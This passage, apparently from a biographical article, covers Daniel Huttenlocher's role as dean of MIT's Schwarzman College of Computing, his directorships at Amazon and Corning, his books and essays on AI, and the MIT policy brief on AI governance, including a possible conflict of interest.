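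The original plan put IDSS under the computing dean alone, but the School of Engineering has since gained a share in it. The Quest is named after the family of David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma. Siegel also co-chairs the college's external advisory committee, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel* (2026).

The department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) was the hardest unit to place. Huttenlocher said in an MIT News announcement that it was hard to imagine an engineering school without electrical engineering or a computing college without computer science. MIT therefore kept the department whole and made it part of both the engineering school and the computing college. Within the department, MIT created three overlapping groups, called faculties, for electrical engineering, computer science, and artificial intelligence and decision-making.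 They started work in January 2020.

The Tech's *EECS department restructures into three overlapping faculties* (2020) explains the reasons for the change. The department couldn't offer enough computing courses, its electrical engineers and computer scientists were at odds, and the divisions between laboratories separated people who worked on similar problems. The working group on structure attributed these problems to classifying every professor as either an electrical engineer or a computer scientist. Under the new arrangement, a professor can belong to more than one faculty. Arvind, the first head of the computer science faculty, warned that the challenge would be making sure the three faculties mixed freely.

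The plan also dealt with the question that had worried Lewis at Cornell. A council of the computing college would review promotion and tenure (a permanent post) for new professors in computer science, and the engineering school's council would do so for those in electrical engineering. MIT would assign each new professor in artificial intelligence and decision-making to one of the two councils when hiring them.

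The college's breadth is clearer in its research units. In 2020 about 275 professors, some counted more than once, belonged to CSAIL, the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, the Operations Research Center or the computational science centre. About 60 per cent had no appointment in EECS or IDSS, and about 30 per cent had none in the School of Engineering. But the college inherited this breadth, since the units existed before it did.

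### How a shared post works

Half of the 50 new posts are core computing posts in EECS, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *New Incoming Faculty*. The other half are shared between another department, such as philosophy, and either EECS or IDSS.

MIT already had more than 1,000 professors, so 25 shared posts would enlarge the faculty by only about 2 per cent. The planners thought that separate hires on that scale would have little effect, and proposed to recruit in clusters of four or five people around a few subjects. The rules for each post in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's 2020 plan were detailed:

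- A written agreement sets out the professor's duties and the process for tenure.
- One unit, usually the home department, leads the tenure review. The second unit takes part and writes a letter, but the two make a single recommendation.
- The professor's teaching should be useful to both units. If they have to divide it, each assigns half.
- If the professor leaves, the post returns to the college, which must normally use it for another shared appointment.

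A single recommendation spares the candidate two tenure reviews. It also usually gives the home department the greater say, so an untenured professor has good reason to put that department's priorities first. Of the two sides of Huttenlocher's tension, the rules favour depth in the home discipline, though the last rule keeps departments from turning a shared post into an ordinary one.

MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Shared Faculty* reports that 20 shared professors have joined, hired through searches in six areas. They include Brian Hedden in philosophy, Anna Huang in music and Mariana Popescu in architecture. A few, such as Bailey Flanigan in political science, work in fields that the critics of 2019 had wanted MIT to fund instead, although each also holds an appointment in computing.

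### Joint teaching, ethics and the building

Common Ground, the college's programme for joint teaching, began because several departments were teaching their own classes in numerical methods and simulation with little coordination. The planners suggested that students learn the common material together and then split into groups for examples from their own disciplines. Professors from other departments could also help to teach crowded classes in subjects such as machine learning. Departments would receive credit for their professors' teaching, since they would otherwise have little reason to lend anyone out.

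The college's ethics programme, Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), also works through existing departments. Its founders wanted to build ethical questions into ordinary computing courses because students can treat separate ethics classes as a formality. They also intended SERC to advise researchers without the power to enforce rules. That probably makes researchers more willing to consult it, but it also means SERC cannot stop a project.

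Two associate deans run SERC. The first were Julie Shah, an aeronautics professor, and David Kaiser, a historian of science. Hedden and Nikos Trichakis, a management professor, now hold the posts. SERC has published teaching cases, gives seed grants to researchers and runs a programme for student scholars. In April 2026 it held a research symposium with panels on AI in education and on aligning AI with human values. Diehl (2026) described the symposium for the college in *The crucial human component in computing and AI*.

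MIT planned a headquarters for the college of at least 150,000 square feet, with room for 65 professors and their students and staff. It cleared a site on Vassar Street that had once housed its cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Huttenlocher now has his office in the new building. The 2020 plan also included a Center for Advanced Studies of Computing, which was to host visiting researchers for a semester or a year. The center depended on substantial fundraising, and it is not on MIT's current organization chart.

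Huttenlocher was still dean in September 2026. Anantha Chandrakasan, the dean of engineering when Huttenlocher started, had become provost, and Paula Hammond had become dean of engineering in January, according to the MIT Office of the Provost's *Leadership announcements from around the Institute* (2026).

That summer the college extended its joint teaching beyond MIT. The AI Educators Pilot brought 19 participants from seven colleges and universities to campus for a week in July, Diehl (2026) reported in *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing launches pilot to help educators teach AI*. They adapted materials for their own classrooms from Modeling with Machine Learning, a Common Ground course in which students apply machine learning to problems in their own disciplines. Huttenlocher said the broader goal was to reach more students by training their instructors. One participant, Wenjin Zhou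 of the University of Massachusetts at Lowell, was starting an AI and data science programme in her department and wanted to know what a computer scientist does once AI can create tools for anyone.

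## Board roles and public positions on AI

Alongside his post at MIT, Huttenlocher is an outside director of Amazon and of Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre. Outside directors don't work for the company. With the rest of the board, they appoint the chief executive, approve strategy and oversee risks, but leave daily decisions to managers.

He also sat on the MacArthur Foundation's board from 2010 to 2022 and chaired it from 2018, according to the foundation's *Past Board Members*. Some older biographies still list that role as current. The foundation announced in *Martha Minow Elected to Chair MacArthur Board* that Minow, a Harvard legal scholar, would take over as chair in June 2022.

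### Amazon and Corning

Huttenlocher joined Amazon's board in September 2016, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement*, a document for shareholders ahead of their annual vote on directors. He chairs the Security Committee, which oversees cybersecurity and data protection and met twice in 2025. He also belongs to the Leadership Development and Compensation Committee, which sets executives' pay and oversees workplace health and safety. A committee he isn't on oversees Amazon's approach to responsible AI, though the full board keeps overall responsibility for risk.

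Amazon pays its outside directors only in shares, which it typically awards every three years. In September 2025 it awarded Huttenlocher 4,695 shares, worth $1,095,757 at the time. He is due a third of them each November from 2026 to 2028 but forfeits any he hasn't yet received if he leaves the board early. Amazon designed the award to provide about $355,000 a year.

Huttenlocher has been a Corning director since February 2015. Corning's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists his 2025 pay as $378,366, including $143,333 in cash. The rest was in stock units, which directors by default receive only when they leave the board. He sits on the Finance Committee and since May 2025 has chaired the Information Technology Committee, which monitors cybersecurity and Corning's own use of AI in research and manufacturing.

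Wendell Weeks, Corning's chief executive, is also an Amazon director, so Huttenlocher helps supervise him on Corning's board and serves with him on Amazon's. Amazon buys from Corning, but Amazon's board judged the payments insignificant for both companies.

The boards of Amazon and Corning both classify Huttenlocher as independent. Amazon is listed on Nasdaq and Corning on the New York Stock Exchange, and under either exchange's rules, an independent director can't be an employee of the company or have another relationship with it that would interfere with his judgement. Boards check for recent employment, family ties to executives and large payments such as consulting fees. Ordinary director pay doesn't count against independence.

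Corning's board considered that Huttenlocher, like four other directors, had a tie to an organisation that did business with the company. It decided that the tie was immaterial because the sums were small relative to the organisation's revenue or below $1 million, and he had no role in the dealings. Corning didn't name the organisation.

These tests are meant to show whether a director is free to challenge the company's managers. A director can pass them all and still profit when the company's shares rise. That financial interest matters more when he also advises the public on how to regulate the company's products.

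### Writing with Kissinger and Schmidt

Huttenlocher wrote his most widely read work on AI with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. "The Metamorphosis", their August 2019 essay in The Atlantic, argued that engineers had built AI piecemeal to solve particular practical problems, and that the combined effect might change how people reason and make decisions. They thought society had barely begun to prepare for this.

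Their book, *The Age of AI* (2021), makes the case at greater length. One of its main examples is the antibiotic halicin. MIT researchers trained a program on about 2,000 molecules, and it picked out halicin from thousands of candidates as likely to kill bacteria. Laboratory tests confirmed the prediction, but the researchers couldn't fully describe the pattern behind it. Huttenlocher and his co-authors thought such cases might reveal a kind of logic that people have not reached and perhaps never will. Societies could respond by confining AI, working with it as a partner or deferring to it, and might choose differently in different fields.

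The book also covers war. Satellites can't count algorithms the way they count missile silos, so rival states may find it harder to judge each other's strength and be more likely to miscalculate. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, listed the need for international agreements among the book's main themes. He recommended it as a short primer and thought its national security implications merited attention, but expected well-informed readers to find little new.

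In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Huttenlocher, Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt argued in The Wall Street Journal that generative AI would open a gap between what people know and what they understand, because a language model gives answers without showing how it reached them. They compared it with the printing press, which spread ideas that readers could follow and check for themselves.

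People have relied on unexplained results before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do this because they could see that it worked, and the same is true of halicin. The argument is more convincing for decisions that nobody can test in time. If a military system warns of an incoming attack, a president has minutes to decide whether to believe it, and a good record in exercises may not be enough reason to trust it.

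Reviewers were often unimpressed by the book. In *The Age of AI*, a review for a US military journal, Sutherlin (2023) found it nebulous and poorly researched. The reviewer in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, thought the book lacked the urgency of an essay that Kissinger had published alone in 2018. In that essay, Kissinger warned that AI would make faster and larger mistakes than people do.

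A 2021 review in The American Prospect raised a more fundamental objection, attributing the AI boom that began around 2010 less to new algorithms than to the concentration of computing power and data in companies whose business depended on surveillance. If that is right, a book about a new kind of intelligence can distract readers from the question of who owns the machines. Huttenlocher and his co-authors devoted a chapter to large online platforms, so they hadn't ignored corporate power, but they were mainly interested in what AI does to human thought and to relations between states. The objection doesn't refute their point about unexplained results, because a program owned by a very powerful company can still be opaque.

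Huttenlocher wrote all three works with two co-authors, so it is hard to tell which opinions began with him. His remarks on regulation are easier to attribute.

### The MIT policy brief

In late 2023, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023) proposed in *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* that the US government use a mixture of regulation and legal liability. Ozdaglar was by then Huttenlocher's deputy dean, and David Goldston directed MIT's Washington office. Thirteen other academics advised them, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. MIT released the brief alongside more specialised papers. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs* lists four, on language models, AI and work, the labelling of AI content, and schools.

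The central proposal is that laws regulating an activity when a person does it should apply in the same way when AI is involved. For example, an employer who may not reject applicants because of their race may not use a program that does so either. The agency that already oversees the activity would continue to do so, and the same principle would apply to governments when they use AI in policing or setting bail. Huttenlocher told MIT that the practical approach was to start with activities that society had already decided were high risk, but added, "We're not saying that's sufficient."

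This approach would be faster because Congress would not have to design a whole new system, which the European Union was then trying to do. It would also leave each problem with officials who know the field, though they would need to learn about AI. Some laws will be awkward to extend. Fraud, for instance, generally requires an intention to deceive. Huttenlocher and colleagues noted that AI doesn't currently have intentions, although its developers and users may.

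They defined AI by what it does, as any technology that makes decisions or recommendations or generates content. This definition should outlast terms such as "large language model", but it is broad enough to include a spreadsheet formula that ranks loan applicants. That breadth does little harm if such formulas only have to comply with existing law, but it would matter if each one also needed a declaration of purpose and an audit.

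The second part of the plan would require providers to declare what a system is for before releasing it, so that regulators know which rules apply and customers know what they are buying. Agencies could specify the form of these declarations, or courts could decide case by case what counts as adequate. Leaving it to the courts is more flexible but depends on customers' ability to demand clear terms and enforce them.

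Many AI products consist of several systems built on top of one another, an arrangement Huttenlocher and colleagues called a stack. For a recruitment tool built on a general model such as GPT-4, their scheme would place most of the responsibility on the company that sells the tool and the employer who uses it. The general model's developer would share responsibility if the model failed to perform as promised, so companies that build on such models should ask for enforceable guarantees.

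Users would sometimes be at fault too. The brief's example is a person who puts a fork in a toaster. Blaming that person is fair only if people generally know what toasters do and that electricity is dangerous. A provider would normally be responsible for harm unless it could show that the user should have known better and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

Audits would check whether systems match their descriptions. Auditing a system before release can catch problems early, but the test data may not resemble real use. Later audits can use real cases, though these may be confidential. Auditors can also design a test to hide a fault or invent one, so Huttenlocher and colleagues wanted public standards. They wanted systems to indicate which factors or data had influenced a result, with stricter rules or heavier liability for systems that reveal less. They did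 not expect audits to reveal exactly how a system reached each conclusion, and thought accurate explanations that people could understand might never be possible. Their response to opacity is more modest than the one in *The Age of AI*.

For problems that no existing agency covers, they suggested a new federal agency with as narrow a scope as possible. Much of the detailed work could go to an organisation like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Huttenlocher himself defended this idea, telling MIT that regulators of such a complex technology need to be responsive, and that the government would not be "handing over the keys to the store" because it would still charter and oversee the organisation.

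### A medical question for a general chatbot

General-purpose models are the hardest case for this approach, because their developers can't list everything people will use them for. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot tells him it is fine, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and he ends up in hospital.

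If the chatbot had posed as a doctor, existing law would be fairly clear, since impersonating a doctor is already illegal. But most general chatbots don't claim to be doctors. The law would treat a pharmacist, a neighbour and the publisher of a medical encyclopedia very differently if each had given the same bad advice, and the principle of treating AI like a person isn't enough to determine which of them the chatbot's developer resembles.

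The other proposals help more. The government could require the developer to declare whether it intends the chatbot to give medical advice. If so, the developer would have to meet whatever medical rules apply. If not, it would need guardrails, such as making the chatbot refer questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. A warning in small print would not be enough. The developer could hardly compare the man to someone who puts a fork in a toaster, because anyone who releases a general chatbot can foresee that people will ask it about their medicines.

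Now suppose he used an app that a pharmacy chain had built on the same model. The chain would be mainly responsible. It could pass some of the cost on to the model's developer if the developer had guaranteed accurate answers about drug interactions, but a small pharmacy may not have the bargaining power to get that guarantee from a large developer.

An audit might also miss the error, because testers tend to write complete questions with the drugs' proper names, while real patients misspell them or forget to mention the warfarin. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggested that developers might have to try out a general model on a limited scale first, then monitor it after release, as drug companies monitor side effects. Monitoring would probably catch more of these mistakes, but patients would lose some privacy.

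It is harder to say how cautious the chatbot should be. A guardrail that blocked every question about medicines would have prevented this injury, but it would also keep correct warnings from people who would never have called a pharmacist. Strict liability for bad answers, with no reward for good ones, would lead developers to block too much. The brief does not include a method for weighing the injuries prevented against the warnings lost.

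### Extreme risks

The brief is about harms such as fake images, surveillance, bias and bad advice. It does not discuss people losing control of AI systems or AI causing a catastrophe. It comes closest when it warns that open-source models, which anyone can modify, make harmful systems easier to build and their spread harder to control.

Some of the proposals, such as trial releases and continued monitoring, could also reduce larger risks. Liability would do less, because it works by making a company pay for the damage it causes, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. It also applies only after the harm, when a court can establish who was responsible.

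*The Age of AI* deals with larger-scale dangers, mainly weapons and the possibility that states will misread each other. Both works predate today's more autonomous agents, so they are weak evidence of what Huttenlocher thinks now. His 2026 comments on MIT's AI Educators Pilot were about teaching.

### Advising on rules for Amazon's products

Amazon would have to follow many of the rules in the brief. It sells access to AI models, including its own, through a service called Bedrock, which it says more than 100,000 companies use. It also designs AI chips and in 2025 launched agents that can work for longer with less supervision. When a company builds a recruitment tool on an Amazon model, Huttenlocher and his colleagues would sometimes hold Amazon partly responsible as the supplier.

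Huttenlocher therefore had a potential conflict of interest when he wrote the brief, whether or not it affected his judgement. As a director he must act in Amazon's interests, and the board describes its primary purpose as building long-term shareholder value. Policymakers are likely to trust his advice as a dean because it comes from a university. A similar conflict could arise if his college bought cloud computing from Amazon or accepted its research money, although he could leave those decisions to someone else.

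There is a reasonable case for being both a dean and an Amazon director. A board that oversees AI products needs members who understand them, and Amazon cites *The Age of AI* among Huttenlocher's qualifications. A dean who has seen how a large company makes decisions may also write more workable rules.

The brief doesn't read like lobbying for Amazon, because it recommends enforceable guarantees, compulsory monitoring and a presumption that the provider is at fault, which would be costly for a company that sells AI models. Other recommendations would suit the industry better, particularly the narrow agency and the reliance on self-regulation. Brokerage firms help to govern FINRA, and AI companies would presumably want a similar say in any organisation modelled on it.

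MIT's biography of Huttenlocher lists both his directorships. The brief identifies him only as dean of the MIT college, and MIT's announcement of the brief doesn't mention Amazon either. Disclosure would not have removed the conflict, but with one added sentence, policymakers would have known that one of the people recommending self-regulation was a director of a company it would cover.
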